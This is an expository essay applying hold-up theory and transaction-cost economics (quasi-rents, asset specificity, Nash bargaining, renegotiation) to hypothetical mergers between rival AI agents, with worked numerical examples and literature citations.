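# Hold-up problems when rival AI agents make merger-specific investments

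## How AI agents could merge, and what hold-up means

In the economics of contracts, a hold-up problem arises when one party to a deal must first spend money or effort that pays off only if the deal goes through. Once that party has invested, the other can demand better terms by threatening to walk away. Economists have studied hold-up between firms since the 1970s, and it is one of their explanations for why companies buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

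The same problem could arise between AI agents. Some writers on AI expect that advanced systems with different goals would often merge instead of trading or fighting. Two merging agents would jointly build a new system to pursue an agreed compromise between their goals, then hand over their resources to it. Building that system might take computing power, data and engineering work that have little use elsewhere. An agent that supplied them first would be in much the same position as a factory that has retooled for a single customer.

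No merger between AI agents has happened, and nobody has built the tools one would need. Claims about such mergers therefore rest on theory, or on inference from human firms and states and from tests of current language models.

### The merger proposal

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which removes some of these costs but adds what economists call agency costs, the expense of keeping managers and staff, who have goals of their own, working toward the owners' goals.

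Dai thought AIs might escape the agency costs. Two AIs could create a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores each outcome by how well it serves an agent's goals). They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new AI. Since it would have no goals besides the agreed ones, nobody would need to supervise it afterwards. The original AIs would have to verify it only once, during construction, whereas the costs of trade would continue for as long as they traded. Dai also guessed that this single check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai suggested that if this reasoning holds, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into one.

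In online discussions the following year, Dai spelled out the steps. One AI proposes a decision algorithm for the joint machine, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build the machine together, each monitoring the construction to make sure the machine runs the agreed algorithm. Finally, each transfers all its resources to the machine and shuts down. Dai called the necessary technology "secure joint construction". It adapts Tim Freeman's earlier suggestion that an AI could prove its source code to a stranger by rebuilding itself from scratch while the stranger watched. Dai did not provide a worked-out design for the technology and openly assumed that the capability would exist.

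Other writers call a deal of this kind a value handshake. In one illustration, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets another that wants to fill it with thumbtacks, and both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

Secure joint construction would enforce an agreement, as a court does, but the agents would still have to bargain over its terms, as Dai noted at the time. A toy model from the 2009 discussions shows how much this leaves unsettled. Two agents each submit a program to a trusted construction service. If the programs are identical, the service builds one machine to run them, and each agent may hand control of its moves to that machine. Suppose the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying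 the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Both can submit a program that cooperates if both agents have handed over control and betrays if either has not. Neither then gains by backing out, so cooperation is stable.

Many other bargains are stable too. In the model, a bargain is stable if it gives each agent at least what it could guarantee itself without the other's help. The machine would enforce a 70–30 division of the gains as reliably as an even one, so the agents have to negotiate which to adopt. Hold-up is a way for one agent to negotiate a larger share after the other has committed itself.

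In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai still thought it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions. Others doubt that rival agents would merge at all. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), advanced AIs "might be capable of various credible commitments unavailable to humans".

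### Why the terms are shares of resources

The weighted average in Dai's first message has an awkward property when the two goals are linear, meaning that each further unit of output is worth as much as the last. Suppose that the merged system controls 100 units of resources, and that it can turn each unit into one crate of paperclips or one crate of staples. One of the original agents wanted paperclips and the other wanted staples. Write *P* and *S* for the number of crates of each, and *w* for the weight on the paperclip goal. The system then maximises

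*wP* + (1 − *w*)*S*, where *P* + *S* = 100.

A unit of resources is worth *w* if it goes to paperclips and 1 − *w* if it goes to staples. At *w* = 0.51, every unit is worth more as paperclips, so the system makes 100 crates of paperclips and no staples. At *w* = 0.49, it makes only staples. A weight of 0.6 also produces only paperclips, and at exactly 0.5 the system is indifferent between all possible splits, so no weight reliably produces a 60–40 split.

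Dai noticed a similar difficulty within two months. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. Each gets nothing if its goal falls short. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they wreck each other in a war or take half the universe each. An AI built to maximise the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the margin were tiny. The AI with the other goal could predict this and would refuse to merge. It would want something close to an even chance, but a system that maximises a fixed weighted sum never has a reason to prefer a coin toss to the better of the two outcomes. By 2009 Dai had moved to cooperative game theory, which studies how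 parties that can make binding agreements might divide a joint gain. Dai's reason was that only a solution of that type gives each AI enough incentive to join.

A weighted sum can split resources between the two goals when returns diminish. If each agent values the logarithm of its output, so that every doubling is worth the same to it, the merged system maximises *w* log *P* + (1 − *w*) log *S*. This is greatest when *w*/*P* = (1 − *w*)/*S*, which gives the paperclip goal a fraction *w* of the resources. But the agents may not value output this way.

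The simpler option is for the agreement to assign each goal a percentage of the merged system's resources. These percentages are the compromise terms. The agents can adjust them in small steps whatever their goals are, so a counterpart in a stronger bargaining position can ask for five more percentage points without asking for everything.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals that people and states might strike before AI transforms the economy, also considers fixed shares. In its main example, the United States and China hold 10 units of resources each. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or falling back to 1. If both value resources logarithmically, this gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed half share, or 5,000 units. The essay concerns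 states that continue to exist side by side rather than merge, but it shows how much two rivals might gain from fixed shares. Forethought concedes that the means of monitoring and enforcing such a deal would be relatively untested.

### What hold-up is

Suppose a car maker offers a metal-parts workshop $150,000, on top of running costs, for a year's supply of one component. The workshop must first spend $100,000 on tooling that fits only this component, so it expects a profit of $50,000.

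Once the tooling is in place it would fetch $20,000 as scrap. The remaining $80,000 is a sunk cost, a cost that the workshop cannot recover once it has paid. The workshop's outside option, which is what it gets if the deal does not go ahead, has dropped from $100,000 in the bank to $20,000 worth of scrap. Suppose that the car maker now announces that times are hard and that it can pay only $60,000. The workshop will finish the year $40,000 down if it agrees, and $80,000 down if it refuses. It agrees. (The sum within the car maker's reach is the part of the agreed payment above what the tooling would earn elsewhere, which economists call a quasi-rent.)

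A workshop that expects this will not buy the tooling. If the parts would have been worth $200,000 to the car maker, the two firms lose a joint gain of $100,000, half of which would have gone to the car maker. "Hold-up" refers both to the demand for better terms and to the loss that results when the investor foresees that demand and does not invest.

Contracts protect investors up to a point. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) uses a power plant beside a coal mine to show their limits. The two companies sign a long contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract did not mention ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal because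 the plant cannot cheaply bring coal from anywhere else. Such an agreement is an incomplete contract, one that leaves some future situations or actions unspecified or unenforceable. The plant's owners could expect some kind of trouble without predicting that it would be over ash. Hart points out that they might therefore build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs.

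Even a contract that covers the point may give little protection. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a printer who has installed a press to serve a newspaper publisher and threatens to pull it out. The threat is illegal, and a court might forbid the printer to carry it out, but it is still credible because even a short interruption would cost the publisher a great deal. Here the supplier pressures the customer, the reverse of the workshop's case. The side with fewer alternatives at a given moment is exposed, and both sides can be exposed at once.

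### Contract or common ownership

Transaction-cost economics studies such problems. It asks why people conduct some dealings by contract between separate parties and others inside a single organisation. It began with a puzzle about firms. Economists in the 1930s described prices as the force that directs production, but Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman inside a company moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to. Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase also explained why long contracts have gaps. The further ahead the parties must look, the less the buyer knows about what it will want,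 so they settle the general terms and leave the details for later.

Oliver Williamson tied this to specific investment. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) says that all complex contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything. The gaps do little harm with standard goods, because a dissatisfied buyer can go to another seller. They cause trouble when one side invests in assets that lose value in any other use. Even if a dozen firms competed for the contract, the buyer and the winner largely depend on each other once the winner has adapted its plant. Williamson predicts simple market contracts for standard goods. As the dependence deepens, he expects longer contracts with safeguards and, at the extreme, common ownership of both stages of production, which economists call vertical integration.

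Klein and colleagues, who credit the phrase "hold up" to the economist Victor Goldberg, likewise offer contracts and vertical integration as the two solutions. They expect firms to choose integration more often as assets become more specialised, on the openly stated assumption that specialisation generally raises the costs of contracting more than the costs of integration. For human firms, Williamson cites a count of more than 800 empirical tests of the general approach by 2006, with results broadly in its favour.

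Dai's choice between trading and merging applies Coase's question about companies to AI agents, with one important difference. Common ownership is a remedy for hold-up between companies, but two AI agents gain common control of their resources only at the last step of the merger. Until then, they are separate parties to a deal, and each depends on the other's good conduct. Dai compares the resources used in ongoing trade with those needed for a single verification. This comparison leaves out what each agent must invest, at its own risk, before the finished system exists and can receive their resources.

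### From agreement to transfer

A merger with specific investments would run through five stages:

1. **Agree terms.** The agents settle the compromise terms, say 50–50, and decide who contributes what to the construction.
2. **Invest.** One or both spend compute, reveal data or adapt their capabilities, and the joint system takes shape.
3. **Possibly renegotiate.** Either agent may ask for new terms before it goes any further.
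4. **Transfer.** Each agent hands its resources to the new system and shuts down.
5. **The merged system runs.** It divides the resources between the two goals according to the terms built into it.

During the first stage, either agent can leave with roughly what it brought. An agent becomes exposed to hold-up in the second stage, when it first makes an investment that it can't recover and that is worth less outside this merger. Its outside option is then worse than when the agents agreed to split 50–50, and the counterpart can refuse to go ahead unless the split changes to 45–55 in its favor.

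The danger remains after the new system is built, because the system is of little use without resources and the counterpart can still withhold its own transfer. If the agents transfer their resources one after the other, the first may be most vulnerable before the second transfers, unless the new system's program protects that agent. Dai proposed a fallback in 2009 that was meant to provide this protection.

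Exposure to hold-up ends when both transfers are complete. By then the original agents no longer exist and have nothing left to withhold, and the program that controls the pooled resources contains the terms. This assumes that the verification in the second stage was sound and that neither agent kept back resources or a running copy of itself. An agent that had kept either could still threaten the merged system in the fifth stage, and the bargaining would start again.

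## Which contributions lose value if the merger fails

How exposed an agent is to hold-up depends on what it contributes. Idle chips can go back to their old work the same day, but a month of computing spent on a half-built joint system may leave the agent with nothing it can use. If the agent contributes data and the merger falls through, it still has the data, but so does the counterpart.

### How much a counterpart can take

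Klein and colleagues illustrate the danger with a numerical example about a printing press. A printer rents the services of an installed press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the cost of the press, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the printer breaks even. The press would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, and a second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

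Klein and colleagues define the quasi-rent on an asset as the excess of its value over its salvage value. For the press this is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The printer would rather keep the press running than remove it at any price above $2,500. But the first publisher can't force the price down that far, because the printer would switch to the second publisher at $3,500. The first publisher can take only the difference between the two offers, $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000, which they call the appropriable part. Without a second publisher, the first could take the whole $3,000.

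The appropriable part is what matters for hold-up, and "quasi-rent" will mean that sum from here on, as it did for the workshop's tooling.

A quasi-rent is different from a profit. The printer makes no profit at $5,500, and at just over $3,500 it loses almost $2,000 a day against its full costs, but it still has no better option than to carry on. A quasi-rent also doesn't depend on a monopoly in the usual sense, since anyone may still be free to enter the trade. An AI agent could start with a hundred possible merger partners and end up with a half-built system that is useful to only one of them.

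Suppose an agent has promised 10 units of compute to a joint system and expects output worth 14 units under the agreed terms. Until the chips are used, it can withdraw and give them other work worth 10, losing only the expected gain of 4. Once the chips have been used for training, suppose the agent could salvage only software worth 3 units if the merger failed. Its quasi-rent, the difference between its agreed return and its best alternative, has then risen from 4 to 11. The agent would now do better to accept an offer of 5, half of what it contributed, than to leave with 3.

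### Sunk costs and specific assets

The tooling and the press are both sunk and specific, but an investment can be sunk without being specific. A nurse can't sell a qualification back to the college, but any hospital will pay for the skills, so no single employer can exploit the sunk cost of the training.

Land can be specific without being sunk. Suppose a haulage firm pays $1 million for land beside a factory to handle the factory's deliveries. The land is worth $1.5 million in that use and $1 million to anyone else. The factory can bargain hard over the extra $500,000, but the haulage firm has little reason to fear buying the land because it can always resell it for what it paid.

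Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, measures an asset's specificity as its value inside a relationship minus its value outside it, using the plants that Fisher Body built to supply General Motors as the example. This measure does not show how much of the original outlay the owner could recover. Hold-up discourages investment most when the difference in value is large and the owner cannot recover the outlay.

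Ordinary accounts are a poor guide to which contributions lose value if a merger fails. Accountants record a lorry as a fixed cost, though its owner can easily use it for another customer. They may record wages as a variable cost, though a firm that has paid staff to learn one customer's unusual procedures can't recover that money if the customer leaves. An AI agent's accounts could mislead in the same way if they recorded chips as a large capital commitment and a few weeks of adaptation as a running expense.

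### Kinds of specific asset

Williamson lists six forms of asset specificity: site, physical, human, dedicated, brand name and temporal. Each carries different risks. Economists developed these categories for factories and employees, so some apply to AI agents better than others.

Site specificity arises when a firm builds a plant next to its partner's to save on transport or inventory, and then can't afford to move it. An agent might build a data centre beside its counterpart's power station, or lay a cable between their two sites. If the merger failed, the agent could move the chips but not the building or the cable. But most of what a merger would need is software, which can run on any suitable machines.

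Physical specificity comes from an asset's design. A die that stamps one car part has no other use, even if it is easy to move. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be processors designed around the joint system's architecture. A well-known solution for dies is for the buyer to own them and lend them to whichever supplier wins the work. Likewise, an agent that wanted custom chips could pay for them itself, and the other agent would then have nothing at stake in them.

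Human specificity comes from learning on the job. An experienced employee knows one firm's machines, records and colleagues, and much of this knowledge is worthless to the next employer. Williamson points out that this specificity may be absent when the parties sign a contract and develop as they carry it out. The same could happen to an agent that gradually learned its counterpart's data formats and methods, and it might have no clear moment to ask for protection.

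Dedicated assets are standard equipment that a supplier buys in unusually large quantity to serve one customer. They lose value if the deal fails because nobody else wants so much of the equipment at once. An agent that doubled its stock of chips to supply the joint system might have to sell half of them at a discount, even though the chips are ordinary.

Temporal specificity arises when a contribution can't be replaced or put to another use in time. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not, although both need printing. A newspaper can't wait for a replacement press, whereas a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country. Magazines fell in between, and their publishers tended to rely on long-term printing contracts. Two merging agents could be in a position like the newspaper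 publisher's if they were racing a third. Each would then have some leverage over the other, even if the other's contribution had many alternative uses, because there would be no time to find them.

(Brand-name capital, such as advertising that ties a firm to a partner's product, matters less here. The original agents shut down when the merger is complete, so they have little reason to build a joint reputation.)

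### Compute

Processors can switch from running one model to running another, so an agent's chips are neither sunk nor specific to the merger until it commits them to the joint system. Before then, an agent that promises its chips gives up little beyond the work they could do in the meantime.

Computing time can't be stored or returned, so once an agent has used it, only the computation's output remains, and that may or may not be useful outside the merger. Developers of current language models usually train broad abilities first, such as writing text and code, and shape the model's conduct afterwards. If two merging agents worked in the same order, the early training would produce a capable system that either could adapt to its own goal if the merger failed. The later work would be far more specific to the merger. An agent that wants only paperclips has no use for training that instils a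 50–50 compromise, or for a proof that the system will keep to it. An agent that contributes compute to the early training may therefore risk less per unit than one that contributes it to the final checks.

All this assumes that the investor can get at the system it paid for. There are three obvious arrangements:

- Both agents hold a full copy throughout. The investor salvages the general abilities, but the counterpart gets them free.
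- Only the counterpart holds the system. The investor salvages nothing, and the counterpart may not need the merger any more.
- The agents encrypt the system so that neither can run it without the other. Nobody can steal it, but nobody can salvage it either.

The encrypted version is the safest against theft, but it has no value outside the merger, so the investor's quasi-rent is as large as it can be. An agent that insisted on encryption to protect its investment would still have to worry about hold-up.

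### Data and methods

If the merger fails, an agent that revealed a dataset or a training method can't make its counterpart forget it. This is a problem even though the agent still has the information, which therefore hardly looks specific compared with a stamping die made for one buyer.

Kenneth Arrow described the underlying difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which examined how well markets would reward people for producing knowledge. He found that information is hard to sell. It costs little to reproduce, so a single buyer can undercut the original seller. Using it productively tends to reveal at least part of it. Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox.

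Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers kept enforceable rights over how others use what they reveal. Such rights are never complete, because it is hard to separate one item of information from similar ones. A cautious buyer may value information at the average for its type. This disadvantages an agent with unusually good data, because its counterpart will offer credit only for ordinary data until it has seen what the agent has.

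Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that Arrow's paradox is narrower than it sounds. Buyers can often tell in advance whether information would be relevant to them, but they don't know whether the seller can obtain it and will report it reliably. This seems right for many AI mergers. An agent that designs medicines knows that a million laboratory results on protein binding would help it, but not whether the other agent has them or whether they are accurate. A sample could settle some of those doubts, as could a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An agent might use one to prove that its model reaches a certain score on a shared test without handing over the model.

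If the joint system needs an agent's data itself, the rival may read that data before the merger fails. How much the owner then loses depends on why the data was valuable. Weather records that help an agent run its own wind farms are just as useful to it after a rival has read them. A list of flaws in the rival's software is worthless once the rival has read it and fixed them. A method that gives its owner a lead, such as a cheaper way to train models, falls in between, because the owner can keep using it but loses the lead.

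*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) models the paradox mathematically as a form of hold-up. An inventor has an idea worth *ω* if an investor backs it, but could get only a fraction *α* of that value alone. If the inventor reveals a portion *d* of the idea, the investor can take it. The investor then has *d*, and the inventor is left with *α*(*ω* − *d*).

Suppose *ω* = 100 and *α* = 0.4. An inventor who reveals everything gets nothing if the investor steals the idea, but gets 40 by staying silent. So the inventor stays silent, the investor gets nothing, and 60 units of possible value are lost. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up on the same proposal, describes the resulting standoff, in which the inventor won't explain the idea before the investor pays and the investor won't pay before hearing it.

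Stephenson and colleagues, several of whom work at cryptocurrency firms, propose to resolve the standoff with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Each side sends in an AI agent, and the inventor's agent reveals the idea there. If the two agree on a price, the program releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. The investor can no longer take the idea without paying, so in the model the two agents split the extra 60 units evenly. The inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. More generally, the inventor's share is (1 + *α*)/2. The agents may make mistakes, but in the model most of the gains are preserved if the investor's budget is capped and the inventor's agent can reject low offers.

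The sealed hardware might fail, and the model puts a limit on what it can protect. Suppose the parties divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Each has a probability *p* of being caught, and being caught costs *C*. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all the colluders escape detection. With *p* = 0.2, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to a quarter of the penalty, and three providers can be trusted with one worth up to about 2.9 times the penalty. The owner of a more valuable secret can still safely reveal part of it.

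This is a theoretical result about an inventor and an investor, and two features of a merger make it harder to apply. First, the penalty *C* may deter a hardware company that fears for its business, but perhaps not a powerful AI agent that controls the hardware itself. Second, the sealed program releases the idea when the two sides reach agreement, but merging agents would still have to build the joint system after that. To be safe, they would have to keep the data sealed until construction was finished and both had transferred their resources. They might be able to train the joint system inside the sealed hardware, but that stage of the work would then depend on machines that both of them trust.

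### Adapted capabilities

An agent might also have to change itself. Suppose it and its counterpart plan in different internal formats, and the joint system will use the counterpart's. The agent could retrain itself to work in the new format, or drop skills that the counterpart already supplies. If the merger then failed, the agent might plan worse than before.

How likely this is depends on how AI systems can be combined. The simplest techniques combine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys this approach, called model merging. Direct averaging requires each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other, so the models need the same architecture. It generally works best when they were also developed from the same starting model. Two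 agents that different developers built separately might meet neither condition.

One agent could rebuild itself on the other's architecture, which would be about as merger-specific as an investment can get. Alternatively, the agents could use a method for combining models with different designs. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) belongs to this line of research, as do the methods FuseChat and Bohdi, both from 2025. A common approach is distillation, in which engineers train one model to reproduce another's outputs. The two models do not need the same internal structure.

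Distillation matters for hold-up because it leaves the teacher unchanged. If two agents both taught a new joint system and the merger then failed, they would lose the computing time and the effort of preparing the lessons but keep their own capabilities. The main risk would instead be leakage, since a counterpart that can question an agent at length can train its own model on the answers. For an agent whose main asset is its capabilities, teaching the joint system may be little different from giving that asset away.

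This research provides only indirect evidence about mergers between rival agents. Engineers who combine today's models control all of them and want a single, more capable model, so benchmarks such as MergeBench test how well the combined model performs. Estimating a quasi-rent would require stopping the process halfway and measuring what each contributor could still do alone, what it would cost to restore that contributor, and what the other side had learned. Existing techniques suggest that different architectures need not force an agent to rebuild itself, but they don't show how much of the work on a joint system would remain useful if the merger failed.

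### What copying can and cannot restore

Even an agent that has to retrain itself can save a copy first, which no human employee can do. If the merger fails, it can delete the altered version and restore the old one with its skills intact. A factory would not fear hold-up over new tooling if it could instantly recover its old tooling and the money it had spent.

Restoring the saved copy brings back the agent's old abilities, but it doesn't recover the compute spent on retraining, the income the changed version failed to earn, or any ground lost to rivals. A copy could also threaten the merged system after the transfer, so a careful counterpart will want proof that none exists. If it demands that proof before construction begins, the agent has to delete its copy at the start and can no longer reverse the change. If the agents delete their copies only at the moment of transfer, each can still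 restore its old abilities while the other might reopen the terms.

Hold-up would be even less of a concern if agents could easily convert their work for new partners. If an agent could translate its data into any format in an hour and rewrite its software in a day, work done for the first partner would be nearly as useful to a second. Hold-up in an AI merger would then mostly involve spent compute, lost time and revealed secrets, which conversion can't recover.

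The agents can also choose how specific to make their investments. Williamson notes that designers can make a product less specific if they accept some loss of performance. In the earlier example, the agent expected a return of 14 units and could salvage 3, leaving a quasi-rent of 11. Suppose a more modular joint system, built from parts that each agent could use alone, would return only 13 but leave 8 to salvage. The quasi-rent falls to 5. The agent gives up one unit of return but is in a much stronger position if its counterpart demands better terms. Klein and colleagues expected firms to make such sacrifices, for example by keeping otherwise unnecessary standby equipment. The risk of hold-up therefore uses up resources even when nobody makes a threat.

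The table applies these distinctions to the main contributions. "Recoverable" means the agent could get back what it put in. The last column assumes that if the merger fails, the counterpart keeps whatever it has received. A stronger counterpart has a better outside option, which affects the bargaining as much as the investor's own losses do.

| Contribution | Recoverable if the merger fails? | Useful elsewhere? | Does handing it over strengthen the counterpart? |
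|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, promised but not transferred | Yes | Yes | No, until the transfer |
| Extra chips bought for the merger | Partly, through resale | Yes, though perhaps not all at once | No, until the transfer |
| Compute spent on general training of the joint system | No | Yes, if the agent has a usable copy | Yes, if the counterpart has a usable copy |
| Compute spent on instilling and verifying the compromise | No | Hardly at all | Very little |
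| Data useful mainly for the agent's own work | The agent keeps the data but can't withdraw it | Yes | Yes, if it is useful to the counterpart too |
| Secret methods and other data valued for exclusivity | The agent keeps the information but loses the secrecy | Less than before, sometimes not at all | Yes, often greatly |
| Skills taught to the joint system by distillation | The skills remain, but the compute is gone | Yes | Yes, if the counterpart can use the outputs or the trained system |
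| The agent's own redesign, with a saved copy | The old abilities return, but the compute and time are gone | The old version is | No, unless the redesign reveals its methods |
| The agent's own redesign, with no saved copy | No | Only so far as the new skills suit other work | Not directly, but it weakens the agent |

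## How renegotiation changes the terms and discourages investment

A quasi-rent is the most a counterpart can take from an investor. How much the counterpart gets depends on how the two agents bargain after the investment, and a careful investor will work that out before spending anything.

### A worked example

Suppose two agents, A and B, would each produce 40 units of output if they stayed separate. A merged system would produce 90, or 120 if A first spent 20 on compute to train it for the resources it would control. This training is useless outside the merger. A would pay for the training from a reserve, so A could still produce 40 alone afterwards but would be 20 worse off than before.

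The investment is worth making because it costs 20 and adds 30. After paying for it, A and B would have 100 between them, compared with 90 if they merged without it and 80 if they stayed apart.

Before A spends anything, the agents agree to share the net gain of 20 equally, so each should finish with 50. Because A also has to cover its costs, the compromise terms give A 70 units of the output and B 50, or about 58% and 42%.

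A then spends 20 units on the training, and B refuses to transfer its resources unless the terms change. Each agent would now get 40 from its own production without the merger, and together they would get 120 with it. They are bargaining over the difference of 40, and an equal split of that gives each of them 60 in total. The 20 that A spent doesn't affect the split, because A can't recover it whatever they agree. After subtracting it, A has 40, the same as if it had never dealt with B.

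A could have done better by merging without the training. The system would then have produced 90, 10 more than the agents could produce separately, and each would have received 45. If A foresees this, it does not invest, because investing would leave it with only 40. The merger still happens, but A and B miss out on 10 units of net output. B also loses, getting 45 instead of the 50 it would have received under the original terms. B would be willing to promise not to reopen the terms, but A has no reason to believe a promise that nobody can enforce.

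An equal split is fairly mild. If B can make one final offer and then leave for good, it can offer A barely more than 40, and A will accept. A then nets 20, half of what it could have had alone, and B gets 80. A's quasi-rent under the original terms was 70 − 40 = 30. B takes 10 of it through an equal split and all 30 through a final offer. Klein notes that theoretical models often assume the counterpart gets half the value of the investor's specific assets, and the equal split does take half of A's 20. This share is a modelling convention, and the counterpart could get more or less than half in a real bargain.

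B can make such a precise final offer only if it knows what the deal is worth to A. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) studies a buyer that invests and a seller that then names a price. If the seller can see how much the buyer values the good, it charges that much, so the buyer invests nothing. If the buyer's valuation is private, a high price might drive the buyer away. Suppose the good will be worth either 1 or 2 to the buyer, whose investment gives it a 40% chance of being worth 2. A price of 2 would earn the seller 0.8 on average, while a price of 1 would earn 1 for certain. The seller therefore charges 1, and the buyer keeps any value its investment adds.

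In Krähmer's model, this secrecy helps the buyer if each further improvement in its chances costs more than the last, and in some cases it removes the inefficiency altogether. Merging agents might not benefit much, because they would have to inspect each other's work closely to verify the joint system, and the inspection could also show each agent how much it can demand from the other.

### Nash bargaining

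The equal splits come from a standard model of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Write *V* for the output the agents can share, *a* and *b* for the outside options of A and B, and *x* for the amount A receives. Nash's solution is the *x* that maximises the product of the two agents' gains from agreeing:

(*x* − *a*)(*V* − *x* − *b*).

The two gains always add up to the same total, so their product is greatest when they are equal. This gives

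*x* = *a* + ½(*V* − *a* − *b*).

Each agent gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is the output left after subtracting both outside options. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions: the parties leave nothing unclaimed, parties in identical positions get identical amounts, changing the units in which a party measures its utility doesn't affect the outcome, and removing a deal they would not have chosen doesn't affect it either.

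A more general version gives A a fraction *β* of the surplus instead of half. *β* would be higher if A were more patient or made more of the offers. B's final offer is the extreme case in which *β* is zero.

The equal-split formula also equals ½(*V* + *a* − *b*), so A loses half a unit for every unit B's outside option improves. For rivals, the outside option may be the prospect of a fight. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that agents with conflicting values should expect to divide things roughly according to each side's chance of winning if they kept fighting for total control, and he summarizes such deals as "might makes right."

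### How much the investor spends

In the worked example, A could spend either 20 on training or nothing. Training would have produced an extra 30 units, but A would have kept only half of them, or 15, which is less than the 20 it would have spent. With two-thirds of the extra units, A would have broken even.

An investor can usually choose how much to spend. Let *i* be A's investment and *V*(*i*) the output of the merged system. A finishes with

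*a* + *β*[*V*(*i*) − *a* − *b*] − *i*.

A invests until one more unit of spending brings it exactly one unit in return. This happens when *βV*′(*i*) = 1, where *V*′(*i*) is the extra output from a further unit of investment and *β* is the share A keeps. The agents' combined payoff would be highest if A continued until *V*′(*i*) = 1. A stops too early because it pays the whole cost of each unit but keeps only part of the extra output.

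Suppose that output is 90 + 12√*i*, so that *V*′(*i*) = 6/√*i*. The efficient investment is 36, which adds 72 units of output for a net gain of 36. With a half share, A invests only 9, which adds 36 units for a net gain of 27. A invests a quarter of the efficient amount, but the agents still get three-quarters of the possible gain because the first units invested are the most productive. The next table shows the results for other values of *β*, with both outside options at 40.

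| A's share of the surplus | A invests | Net gain from the investment | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| One quarter | 2.25 | 15.75 | 44.75 | 61 |
| Half | 9 | 27 | 54 | 63 |
| Three quarters | 20.25 | 33.75 | 67.75 | 56 |
| All | 36 | 36 | 86 | 40 |

B does best when it gets a little over half of the surplus. If B could take all of it, A would invest nothing, the surplus would be small, and B would end up with only 50.

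*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) models a firm that chooses its capital investment and bargains with a union over wages. If the union has any power, the firm invests less and its shareholders earn less than they would under a binding contract. The union also does worse than under a binding contract if its power is above a critical level, but better if its power is below it.

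Grout also found that the firm behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price. This implicit price rises with the union's power and depends on the capital's resale value. Similarly, with an equal split and no salvage value, A treats each unit of investment as though it cost 2. If A could recover half of its spending by leaving, it would treat each unit as though it cost 1.5 and would invest 16 instead of 9. Salvage value therefore encourages investment even if the merger succeeds and A never salvages anything.

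### From no contract to a renegotiated one

Grout's model has no binding contracts, so it leaves open how much a contract could help. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) considers parties with an incomplete contract, who could include a procedure for revising its terms later. It concludes that their ability to tear up the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions they can usefully write in.

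A and B might agree, for example, that any request for new terms permanently cancels the merger. If B asks anyway, the two would together lose 40 units by carrying out the threat. Both would rather sign a new agreement, and B knows this when it makes its request.

Later theorists made renegotiation part of the definition of hold-up. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) defines hold-up as the constraint that renegotiation places on designing a contract to motivate investment. In its model, the buyer can see whether the seller has invested, but a court cannot verify it, so the contract cannot simply reward the seller for investing. Some contracts, including certain option contracts, can still motivate investment, depending on which party takes the step that completes the trade.

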